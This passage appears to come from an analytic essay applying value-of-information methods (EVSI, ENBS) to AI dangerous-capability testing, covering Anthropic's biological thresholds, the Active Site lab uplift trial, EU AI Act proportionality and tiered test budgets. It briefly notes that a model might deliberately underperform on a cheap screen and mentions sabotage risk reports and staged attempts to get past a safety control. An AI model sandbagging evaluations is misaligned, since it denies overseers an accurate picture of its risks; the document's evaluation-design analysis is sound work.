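Anthropic has since replaced its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons with one called CB-1, and added CB-2 for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It treats its most capable models as if they do, and spends less time on the question when safeguards are already in place. It may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. These choices follow VOI reasoning, but without numerical estimates.

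Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2. Experts who tested the model found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Anthropic still gave it the extra restrictions on biology research that it had chosen for Mythos 5. If crossing CB-2 would require little more than these restrictions, adding them as a precaution has again made the test result matter much less to the choice of safeguards.

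Anthropic did something similar with a threshold for AI that can automate AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, without waiting for one to cross the threshold.

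Organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company already suspects that the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, so finding out who is using it is now more useful than further testing whether it is dangerous.

### Whether tests can give enough assurance

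In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should not rely mainly on evaluations to establish that a model is safe. An evaluation can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because the testers may have failed to elicit everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluations can reliably predict what future models will do or assess the risks from AI systems that act on their own.

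Anthropic's experience partly supports them. In 2024 the company disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, though it thought this probably made little difference. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Slower studies didn't settle how high the risk was, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

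A test can be useful without giving assurance. The 80% test misses a fifth of dangerous models but still has value when safeguards cost 40, and imperfect tests let Anthropic avoid adding safeguards to Sonnet 4 that it thought the model did not need. But the developer needs to know roughly how accurate the test is. If the developer thinks the test is equally likely to catch 80% or 50% of dangerous models, the average is 65%, just under the 66% needed, so the test is worth nothing.

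Their objection is strongest where the default is already to take precautions. A test can then change the decision only by showing that a model is safe, which is what evaluations do worst. Where the default is to release without the extra safeguards, as it is for thresholds that a developer thinks are still some way off, a test is useful because it can reveal danger, which evaluations do much better.

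A developer can help outsiders judge its tests by saying in advance which results would count as dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company knew what score would have changed the verdict. Without knowing that score, outsiders cannot calculate what the tests were worth or be sure that any result would have made a difference.

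### Whose payoffs count

A developer bears the cost of safeguards, including lost sales, while most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on other people. Suppose the developer in the release example counts only a tenth of the harm that safeguards would prevent, 96 units instead of 960. Safeguards that cost 40 are then no longer worth adding from the developer's point of view, because their expected cost is 36 and their expected benefit to it is only 9.6.

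The 80% test is then worth 4.1 to the developer, less than the 9 it costs in staff, computing and delay in the earlier example, so the developer doesn't run it. If all the harm counted, running the test and acting on the result would be worth 73.2 more than what this developer does, but 60 of that would come from adding the safeguards without a test.

Cheap safeguards narrow this gap. If they cost 5, even a developer that counts only a tenth of the harm will add them without a test, since an expected cost of 4.5 is less than 9.6. Cheaper safeguards may therefore do more for the public than better evaluations, at least while developers decide for themselves.

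Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight a company gives to harm to others in its decisions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one human uplift trial among seven leading developers, and Anthropic had run it. A developer that ignores harm to others would have little reason to pay for a trial, but so would one that had already decided to add the safeguards whatever the trial found.

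Companies can also be too cautious. According to Anthropic, researchers still could not use Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development after the August update. This also harms patients who would have benefited from that research, and a company worried mainly about a scandal might give them too little weight.

The developer also writes the thresholds and can change them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy again and separated what it would do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that this broke promises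 people had relied on. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But it raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

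## How large a trial of AI help with biology should be

Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before settling whether the model needed them, partly because the result of an uplift trial fell too close to the company's limit. A larger trial would have been more precise, but each extra participant costs money, and at some point the added precision isn't worth the cost. An analyst can find that point by calculating the expected value of sample information (EVSI).

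### What the largest laboratory trial found

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models, with safety classifiers turned off, while the other 76 people could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each result came from.

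The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

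Both intervals are consistent with AI hindering novices, making no difference or more than doubling their success rate. If expected harm is proportional to the success rate, as in the cyber risk models, the trial was too small to show whether AI doubles it. The result is more informative in percentage points, because the same counts put the difference in success rates between roughly −10 and +7 points. A developer who would add safeguards only for an increase of 15 points could conclude that these models, on these tasks, fell short of that.

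Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size with a power calculation, which finds how many participants a trial needs for a good chance of a statistically significant result. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, and needed about 75 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Forecasters in a companion survey had expected 12% and 27%, for which a standard formula gives about 115 people per group. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 per group.

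The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, according to METR (2026). It led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once respondents had seen the result and each other's forecasts. The respondents also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. These findings measure a trial's value by how it changes beliefs, but they don't show how many people to recruit.

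### Putting a value on each size

To choose a trial's size, an analyst calculates EVSI for several sizes, subtracts the cost of each trial to get its expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), and picks the size with the highest ENBS.

In this invented example, a developer is deciding whether to add safeguards to a model. Uplift is the increase in novices' success rate from using the model, in percentage points. The safeguards' net value is zero if uplift is 15 points, and it rises by $2 million with each additional point of uplift. The developer's prior for uplift is a bell curve centered on 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Because the expected uplift is below 15 points, the developer would release the model without the safeguards if there were no trial, with a 31% chance that this is the wrong choice.

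People's results have a standard deviation of 40 points, as on a pass-or-fail task that one person in five passes. With 50 people in each group, the trial's estimate of uplift has a standard error of 8 points. Bayes' theorem then gives the trial 61% of the weight and the prior 39%. If the trial finds an uplift of 28 points, the developer's estimate rises from 10 to 21. That is 6 points above break-even, so adding the safeguards gains an expected $12 million. If the trial finds 16 points, the estimate rises only to 13.7, and the developer still leaves the safeguards off. The developer adds them only if the trial finds more than about 18 points. The chance of that is just over 26%, and the gain then averages $9.4 million. Otherwise the gain is zero, so the trial is worth about $2.5 million.

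When the prior and the trial's errors both follow bell curves and the payoff rises in a straight line, a formula does all this at once:

EVSI = k × s × [φ(u) − u × (1 − Φ(u))]

- k is the value of one point of uplift, here $2 million.
- s is the standard deviation of the estimate the developer will hold after the trial, as it looks beforehand. A more informative trial has a larger s.
- u is the distance from the prior mean to break-even, divided by s.
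- φ(u) is the height of a standard bell curve at u.
- Φ(u) is the area under that curve to the left of u, so 1 − Φ(u) is the chance that the trial changes the decision.

If σ₀ is the standard deviation of the prior, σ is the standard deviation of people's results and n is the number of people per arm,

s = σ₀² / √(σ₀² + 2σ²/n)

With 50 people per arm, s is 100/√(100 + 64), or 7.8 points, and u is 5/7.8, or 0.64. As n grows, s approaches 10, the standard deviation of the prior, and EVSI approaches the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is $4.0 million. In the table, the trial is assumed to cost $300,000 plus $10,000 per person, and all sums are in millions of dollars.

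| People per arm | EVSI | Cost | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 48 | 2.43 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| 64 | 2.70 | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| 128 | 3.22 | 2.86 | 0.36 |
| 150 | 3.32 | 3.30 | 0.02 |

The best size is about 50 people per arm, but the exact number hardly matters, because any size from 32 to 64 gives an ENBS within about $110,000 of the maximum.

The fixed cost affects whether to run the trial but not how large to make it. The best size depends on the cost of each extra person. METR says most of the Active Site trial's cost was fixed. Suppose the trial in the example cost $1.4 million plus about $3,300 per person, which also comes to $1.9 million for 153 people. The best size would then be about 105 people per arm, and a trial with fewer than about 20 per arm would cost more than its results were worth.

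### What a power calculation leaves out

A researcher using a conventional power calculation might want a 90% chance of detecting an uplift of 15 points at the 5% significance level. That takes 150 people per arm, three times the best size, and reduces the trial's ENBS to about $15,000. If each person cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, the best size would be about 210 per arm, but the power calculation would still give 150 because it doesn't include the cost of a participant or the value of a better decision.

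With 150 people per arm, any observed uplift above about 9 points is significantly different from zero, but the developer should add the safeguards only if the trial finds an uplift of more than about 16 points. A result of 12 points would therefore be statistically significant but would not change the decision.

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, make a similar comparison with real data. A British model predicts which patients in hospital with COVID-19 will get worse. They imagined that no one had yet tested the model in London and asked how many patients a local study would need. Conventional rules require a certain precision for each of several measures of accuracy, and the study would need 1,056 patients to meet the most demanding of these requirements. To have a 90% chance of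 reaching that precision, it would need 1,181.

The calibration slope, which shows whether the model's predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough, required the largest sample, 1,181 patients. A sample of 522 would meet every other requirement, and increasing it to 1,181 would add only 8.8% to the expected gain from the study. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore recommended 522. A sample of 306 would give a 90% chance of correctly identifying whether doctors should use the model, treat everyone or treat no one.

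Dividing the expected value of sample information (EVSI) by the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) gives the share of the loss from uncertainty that a study is expected to remove. In the uplift example, a trial with 50 people per arm is expected to remove 62%. This share is useful when people can't agree on a price for harm, k, because k cancels out. But the analyst still needs a price to calculate the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS).

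Companies could use the same method for AI pilots. PilotGate, the software that accompanies *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot*, applies a formula for bell curves to some invented projects:

| Project | Cost of live pilot | EVPI | EVSI | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends refunds to staff | $80,000 | $157,211 | $151,051 | Fund |
| AI carries out refunds after approval | $140,000 | $341,766 | $335,104 | Redesign first |
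| AI carries out refunds by itself | $200,000 | $88,629 | $86,105 | Don't fund live pilot |

The third pilot fails on EVPI alone, so its design doesn't matter. The second has the highest EVSI but doesn't qualify, because the company's risk rules would forbid the full rollout whatever the pilot found. Its EVSI is therefore calculated for a decision the company can't make. The pilot would handle 150 refunds a day with a $50 limit, and the rollout would handle 1,644 a day with a $200 limit.

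In all three cases, EVSI is at least 96% of EVPI. If the cost of a pilot depends much on the number of cases, a smaller pilot would probably have a higher ENBS. The figures assume that the pilot measures the right thing almost perfectly, which real pilots rarely do. PilotGate's test of a safety control looks more typical. Its 59 staged attempts to get past the control have an EVSI of about $365,000, about a third of the EVPI.

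### Why a very small trial can be worth nothing

Radner and Stiglitz (1984) showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no value, so information has increasing returns at first. The first few participants in a trial may therefore not teach the most, though people often assume they do. *Expanding Multi-Market Monopoly and Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2021) calls their paper influential but notes that it covers only signals with a finite number of possible results.

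Weak evidence seldom changes a decision when one option is clearly ahead. In the release example, the test that caught 60% of dangerous models was worth nothing. In the uplift example, any trial has some value, because a bell curve allows for extreme results, but a very small trial has little. A trial with one person per arm is worth about $2,000 and would cost $20,000 even without the fixed cost. The value rises to $35,000 with two people per arm and $195,000 with four. Until there are about six people per arm, each additional pair of participants adds more value than the last.

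A funder with $1 million could therefore waste all of it by spreading it over many tiny trials, each too small to change a decision. But this depends on the developer's prior estimate of uplift. If that estimate were exactly at break-even, any evidence could change the decision, and a trial with one person per arm would be worth $1.4 million. Small trials are most useful when the options are close in expected value and the stakes are high.

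A small trial can also do harm if people ignore what they knew before it. Sadatsafavi and colleagues assume that decision-makers will rely on the new study alone, which they say is current practice. Suppose the developer does this and adds safeguards whenever the trial finds more than 15 points of uplift. With eight people per arm, the trial then has a value of −$0.6 million before costs, because the developer too often reacts to noise. Even a free trial would need at least 12 people per arm to be worth running. The theorem that free information cannot hurt doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the developer combines the result with the prior. With 50 people per arm, ignoring the prior costs only about $0.2 million.

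Sometimes a pilot has to pass a significance test before anyone will fund a larger trial. Li and colleagues showed that a very small pilot should then recruit from a single group. The best group depends on how large an effect the researchers expect in it, how well its result predicts the effect in everyone else, and how much it costs to recruit. A small uplift pilot might therefore enroll only science students, if researchers expected AI to help those students most and thought the result would apply to other people.

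### When there is no simple formula

The formula doesn't work for a model with several options, interacting risks or nonlinear payoffs. For such a model, the analyst has to simulate the trial many times. *The Last Expectation* (Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub, 2026) points out that most of the computing goes into searching for the best decision after each simulated result.

One solution extends the regression shortcut that medical analysts use for single inputs. The analyst simulates one trial for each run of the model and reduces its data to a summary, such as the difference in success rates between the two arms. For each option, the analyst then fits a curve of net benefit against this summary to estimate what the option would be worth after each result. Straub and colleagues treat the simulated study data as one more uncertain input, so calculating EVSI takes no more computation than calculating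 the value of any other input.

The analyst can also choose the imagined results more cleverly. Stratified sampling spreads them evenly over the range of possibilities. Importance sampling draws more of the results that matter most, then gives each of them less weight in the average. A control variate is a related quantity whose average is easier to find, which the analyst uses to correct errors in the harder estimate. Friedli and colleagues tried all three methods on a problem with a known answer, a structure subject to fatigue, and a slope that might collapse. The best method depended heavily on the problem.

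Simulation also lets analysts include the ways real studies go wrong. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) finds that the standard corrections add too few participants to make up for missing data. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026) extends EVSI to studies without random assignment, where the people who choose to use a treatment may differ from those who don't.

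### What a larger sample cannot fix

The task a trial sets may not resemble what an attacker would have to do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based tasks, many of them multiple-choice questions, and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. Active Site's laboratory trial had a pooled estimate of uplift by a factor of 1.42. Someone who had only the first study might have expected far more uplift in the laboratory than Active Site found, and testing thousands more people on the same computer-based tasks would not have corrected that expectation.

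Laboratory trials have biases too. The Active Site trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and separated the work into distinct tasks, which an attacker could not count on. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better. The trial also tested only novices, so it is weak evidence of how much AI would help a team of experts. The term "uplift" can also mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using it as a label for such studies because the term doesn't specify the design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect.

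An analyst can include this kind of error in EVSI by treating it as a second source of uncertainty. Suppose the uplift on the trial's task could differ from the uplift in the real world in either direction, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If τ is that standard deviation,

s = σ₀² / √(σ₀² + τ² + 2σ²/n)

Increasing n shrinks only the last term. Even a trial with unlimited participants is now worth only $2.0 million, the same as a trial with 32 people per arm and a perfectly representative task. The best size falls from 50 people per arm to about 28, and its ENBS falls from $1.17 million to $0.3 million.

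For a developer who had planned for 50 people per arm, doubling the sample would add $0.24 million of value and cost $1 million. Finding a more realistic task that halved the mismatch would add about $0.7 million. Researchers with money left over should therefore usually improve the task before adding people, unless they are already confident that the task is realistic.

Measuring partial progress can also help. So few people in the Active Site trial finished the core tasks that the researchers learned little from pass-or-fail scores. When they looked at how far each person got, they estimated an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. But data on partial progress is useful to a developer only if that progress predicts harm, and someone who gets further but still fails may cause no harm.

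### Results that go out of date

AI companies released four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed the participants' conversations with AI and found that it had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift.

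Newer models have also improved people's work outside biology. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a piece of AI training software. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An uplift figure for Opus 4.6 would have been badly out of date for anyone using Fable 5.

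Part of the loss comes from waiting for results. Suppose the $2 million per point builds up evenly over the year that a model is in use, and the trial takes four months. If the developer releases the model without safeguards while the trial runs and can add them later, the result can affect only two-thirds of the value. The best trial then shrinks to about 36 people per arm, with an ENBS of about $0.4 million.

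The loss is greater if the decision is about the next model. Suppose the estimate for the new model rises by only half a point for each point by which the old model's uplift exceeds expectations, and the new model's expected uplift is still 5 points below break-even. A trial of the old model with 50 people per arm is then worth $0.37 million but costs $1.3 million. Even an unlimited trial would be worth only $0.83 million, and a trial of any size would cost more than it is worth.

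Progress can also make an old result more valuable. If the developer expects the new model to give 5 points more uplift than the old one, its estimate moves to break-even, where evidence is most likely to change the decision. A trial with 50 people per arm is then worth $6.2 million, if its findings about the old model apply fully to the new one. If the expected increase is 20 points, safeguards are almost certainly worth adding, and the same trial is worth less than $0.2 million.

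Some findings stay useful longer than others. The Active Site trial also measured how well novices do without AI, which METR says was previously a major point of disagreement. That baseline should change more slowly than the models do, and later trials can use it to plan their size. PilotGate uses a simpler rule and stops giving credit for tests of safety controls after 180 days, though it presents this limit as an assumption.

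METR suggests running in-depth trials about every six months, alongside quicker tests of each new model. This works if the developer can still tighten the model's safeguards after a bad result, but not if anyone can download the model, since the developer can't take it back. METR also notes that adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are there. A developer that expects to replace its model soon may get more for its money by testing a second model than by testing the first more precisely.

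## Dividing a limited testing effort: the EU rule and models of test budgets

A developer that has worked out how large one trial should be still has to decide which tests to run and in what order. In the European Union, this is partly a legal question. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate those models for systemic risks. EU law also requires regulators to act proportionately, which limits how much testing they can demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) examined how that principle applies to AI. The article, published in *Science*, grew out of workshops at the European AI Office, where both lead authors work.

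### Suitable, necessary and balanced

A proportionate evaluation has to meet three conditions:

- It is suitable if it gives at least a minimum of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest checking whether the test is realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less of a burden. The burden includes money, computing, staff time and interference with the company's business.
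- It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

The conditions are easier to see on a chart with burden on the horizontal axis and effectiveness on the vertical axis. Each evaluation method forms a curve, because testers can vary the effort they put into it, for example by changing the number of tasks. Suitability sets a minimum effectiveness. Necessity leaves only the points on the upper edge of all the curves, called the Pareto frontier, where nobody can get more information without adding to the burden. Balancing means choosing one point on this frontier.

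Mougan and colleagues apply this to the risk that someone uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing evaluations.

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Find and exploit artificial flaws, with the relevant code pointed out | Low |
| BountyBench | Complete a wider range of tasks, in conditions closer to those of a human expert | Higher, with several systems to set up |
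| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws from start to finish, in a larger and more varied set | Apparently the highest |

A model that fails HonestCyberEval, even with the hints, is unlikely to manage a real attack, but passing it is only weak evidence of danger. CyberGym gives better evidence whether a model passes or fails. Mougan and colleagues conclude that each method is the least burdensome way to reach some level of effectiveness, so the necessity condition rules out none of the three and the regulator has to rely on balancing.

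The available science is not enough to settle the balancing. The article gives no figures for the effectiveness or burden of the three evaluations, and Mougan and colleagues say that comparing informational value "cannot rely on a single metric". They call for research on a set of measures, and for a normative judgment where the evidence is incomplete.

### What a single measure would need

To calculate the expected value of sample information (EVSI), a regulator would need the developer's options, payoffs that include harm to the public, a prior and the evaluation's error rates. The error rates may be the hardest to get, because nobody knows how often CyberGym would miss a model that could help with a serious attack.

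With those inputs, the regulator could restate all three conditions. An evaluation is suitable if its EVSI reaches some minimum above zero. It is necessary if no cheaper evaluation has an EVSI at least as high, and balanced if its expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is not clearly negative. Under VOI analysis, the regulator would go further and choose the evaluation with the highest ENBS, whereas the law allows it some discretion.

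In the release example, the 80% test is worth 13.2 and costs 9, including delay. The test that catches 95% of dangerous models but flags 40% of safe ones is worth 16.8. If this screen costs only 1, the 80% test is not necessary. At a prior of 1%, the screen is worth nothing, so the 80% test meets the necessity requirement, but it fails the balance requirement because it is worth less than it costs. This fits Mougan and colleagues' claim that the frontier's shape depends on the model and how the company releases it.

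A single number would still depend on a normative judgment, but most of that judgment would move into the payoffs and the prior, where other people can see it and object. For example, Mougan and colleagues think a regulator should weigh the burden against the size of the company and consider whether the company created its own constraints. An analyst could include this by weighting costs differently for different companies, but would have to state the weights.

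### A cheap screen before a full evaluation

Mougan and colleagues suggest testing in tiers. A developer starts with cheap, simple tests and moves to more demanding ones only if the first results are inconclusive or worrying.

Suppose the developer in the release example can buy the cheap screen for 1 unit and a perfect evaluation for 15.

| Strategy | Payoff before testing costs | Average testing cost | Net payoff |
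|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Screen only | 66.8 | 1 | 65.8 |
| Full evaluation always | 86 | 15 | 71 |
| Screen, then full evaluation if flagged | 81.2 | 7.8 | 73.4 |

Out of 1,000 models like this one, the screen flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 360 of the 900 safe ones. A flag raises the probability of danger to 21%. The developer would then add safeguards, and a perfect evaluation is worth 31.6 because it would probably show that the safeguards are unnecessary. A clear result lowers the probability of danger to 0.9%. The full evaluation is then worth 8.8, which is less than its price, so the developer should stop testing and release the model in the standard way.

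Screening first saves an average of 8.2 units in evaluation costs compared with always running the full evaluation. But the screen itself costs 1 unit, and it misses five dangerous models in every 1,000, which adds an average loss of 4.8 units.

Tiered testing is the best strategy only if the full evaluation costs between about 10.6 and 31.6. If it costs less, the developer should skip the screen and always run the full evaluation, and if it costs more, the developer should use only the screen. The screen also has to catch more than about 92% of dangerous models, or the developer would do better to evaluate every model fully. This is hard for a simple test to achieve, especially if a model might deliberately underperform on it.

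The full evaluation is also worth more when the possible harm is larger. If releasing a dangerous model in the standard way had a payoff of −2000 instead of −1000, it would be worth 18 to run the full evaluation even after a clear screen, so the developer should run it every time. The precautionary principle in EU law also favors more testing in such cases. Mougan and colleagues say evaluators should continue until they have enough confidence in their estimate of the risk, but a VOI analyst would ask how much confidence is worth the testing needed to get it.

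### Choosing the next test and knowing when to stop

An analyst can list every strategy when there are two tests, but there are too many to list when there are ten tests with several possible results each. One shortcut is to look a single step ahead. The analyst calculates the EVSI of each available test as if it would be the last, subtracts its cost to get the ENBS, and runs the test with the highest ENBS. The analyst stops when no test has a positive ENBS. Researchers call the expected gain from the next experiment the knowledge gradient.

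Looking one step ahead works badly when the first result is worth little by itself, as in a very small trial. In the release example, the test that catches 60% of dangerous models is worth nothing on its own. But if the developer runs it twice and the errors are independent, two clear results lower the probability of danger to 2.1%, below the 4% threshold, and the pair is worth 13.8. If each run costs 3, a developer looking only one step ahead would never run the first test. If at most two runs are possible, the best plan is to run the test once and repeat it only after a clear result, which is worth about 8.2 after subtracting the expected cost of testing.

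The same effect can make spreading tests evenly a mistake. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* considers how to divide a measurement budget when choosing the best of several alternatives. If many of the alternatives are identical, ignoring some completely is often better than measuring them all equally. Suppose a tester can run the 60% test four times and has four models to assess, each with its own release decision. One run on each model, which a rule of equal testing would require, is worth nothing. Two runs on each of two models are worth 27.6 in total, and four runs on one model are worth 21.2.

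The shortcut is safer when each extra test adds less than the one before. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) derived a performance bound for the method under a condition of this kind, called submodularity, and showed that the condition holds in a problem with two alternatives. When extra tests don't add less and less, an analyst can look several steps ahead or value a block of runs together, as with the two runs of the 60% test.

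Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found an exact rule for a different problem. A searcher has several options of unknown worth, can pay to find out what each one is worth, and will end up taking the best one found. The searcher first works out a reservation price for each option. This is the sure payoff z at which it would make no difference whether the searcher inspected the option or not. If c is the cost of inspection and X is the unknown worth,

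c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

*Optimal Search and One-Sided Search* (University of Helsinki, 2015) gives a version of this equation that includes delay. The searcher inspects options in descending order of reservation price and stops when the best find so far is worth at least as much as the highest remaining reservation price.

In an invented example, a developer needs one new safeguard and has two designs. Design A is equally likely to be worth 50 or 70. Design B has a 25% chance of being worth 120 and is otherwise worth nothing. Testing either design costs 5 and reveals its worth. The reservation price is 60 for A and 100 for B, so the developer should test B first, and test A only if B fails, even though A is worth twice as much on average. Testing B first has an expected payoff of 66.25, compared with 65 for testing A first.

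Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher can't take an option without inspecting it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped that assumption and found that this can change both the best order of inspection and when to stop. In the example, if B fails, the developer should deploy A without testing it, because the test would cost 5 and could not change the choice. Skipping the test raises the expected payoff to 70. A developer can usually release a model or deploy a safeguard untested, so Doval's version is often closer to the real problem, but it has no equally simple general rule.

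The rule also assumes that the options are independent and that only the best find counts. Counting only the best find suits a search for a good safeguard, but not a search for dangers, where finding the worst one is no reason to ignore the others.

### Tests that duplicate or complete each other

The value of two tests together generally isn't the sum of their separate values. Suppose two teams each offer the developer the 80% test, worth 13.2. If both teams use the same methods and always make the same mistakes, the pair is still worth 13.2. If their errors are independent, the pair is worth 25.3, which is nearly the sum. Evaluations of AI models may share blind spots. For instance, if testers don't know how to get the best performance out of a model, several of their tests could miss the same ability. A developer may therefore get more from a second test that works differently from the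 first, even if it is less accurate.

Other tests are valuable only together. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous in biology and, independently, a 10% chance of being dangerous in cybersecurity. One set of safeguards covers both, and the payoffs are the same as before if the model is dangerous in either way. A perfect biology test alone is worth nothing, because even if it finds no danger, the 10% chance of a cyber danger is reason enough to keep the safeguards. The same is true of a perfect cyber test. Together the tests are worth 32.4 units, because there is an 81% chance that they show the model is safe in both respects, which saves 40 units.

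A regulator that judged evaluations one at a time would handle both cases badly. It could approve two tests with the same blind spots, since each looks worthwhile by itself, and reject both the biology test and the cyber test, since neither alone has any benefit to justify its burden. The necessity and balancing conditions, as Mougan and colleagues describe them, compare individual evaluations. A regulator could avoid the problem by applying the conditions to sets of tests, though the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of tests, reaching 1,023 for ten tests.

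The calculation is simpler if the developer can add biology safeguards and cyber safeguards separately. Each test then informs a separate decision, and if the payoffs from the two decisions add up, the values of the tests do too. How a developer designs its safeguards therefore affects which tests it should run.

### Comparing tests from different departments

A company might ask its biology and cybersecurity teams to value their own tests, then fund the most valuable ones. This can go wrong even if the teams work on separate decisions and calculate correctly. Hazen and Abbas, in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, compared two measures of the value of information. These are the increase in expected utility and the buying price, which is the most that a decision-maker should pay for the information.

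They give an example of two departments with the same attitude to risk. Each department's utility curve flattens as payoffs rise, and a number called the risk tolerance sets how quickly. The table shows the example for a risk tolerance of $3,000.

| | Department 1 | Department 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | $0 | $1,000 |
| Risky option | Gain or lose $1,000, with even odds | 90% chance of gaining $2,000, otherwise lose $2,000 |
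| Utility gained from knowing how the risky option will turn out | 0.142 | 0.123 |
| Buying price of that knowledge | $459 | $623 |

Department 1 appears to have the more valuable question if headquarters compares utilities, but Department 2 would pay more for its answer. Department 2 already expects a higher payoff, and because the utility curve flattens, an extra dollar adds less utility when the payoff is high.

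Hazen and Abbas proved that the two measures are certain to rank questions from different decisions in the same order only if the decision-maker is neutral about risk. The release example assumes risk neutrality, so its figures don't have this problem. Hazen and Abbas favor the buying price for organizations that dislike risk. They show that if an organization's utility curve is exponential, like the one in the example, and a department's payoffs are independent of everyone else's, the buying price is the same whether the department or headquarters calculates it. Abbas says in *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information* (Gruet, 2026) that most people use the utility increase, partly because it is easier to calculate.

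The advice is sound for an oil company with drilling sites in different countries, which is one of their examples. An AI company's departments are less independent. A biology team and a cyber team test the same model, and a disaster in either area could stop the company from selling it, so headquarters would have to value the tests together.

### Spreading tests over levels of danger

A developer also has to prepare tests for models that don't exist yet. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modeled how testing could track danger as AI improves. They assume that danger can be measured on a single scale and that tests never give false alarms. In their setup, testers estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects.

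How well the tests work at danger level u is given by a detection rate, r(u). Suppose there is a threshold y* at which the developer would want to act. Once a model's true danger has risen to y, the chance that the tests have still not shown it to be past the threshold is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

In their examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. The table shows how often the tests would miss the crossing entirely, and how late they would detect it in the remaining cases.

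| Detection rate | Chance of missing the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Under 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
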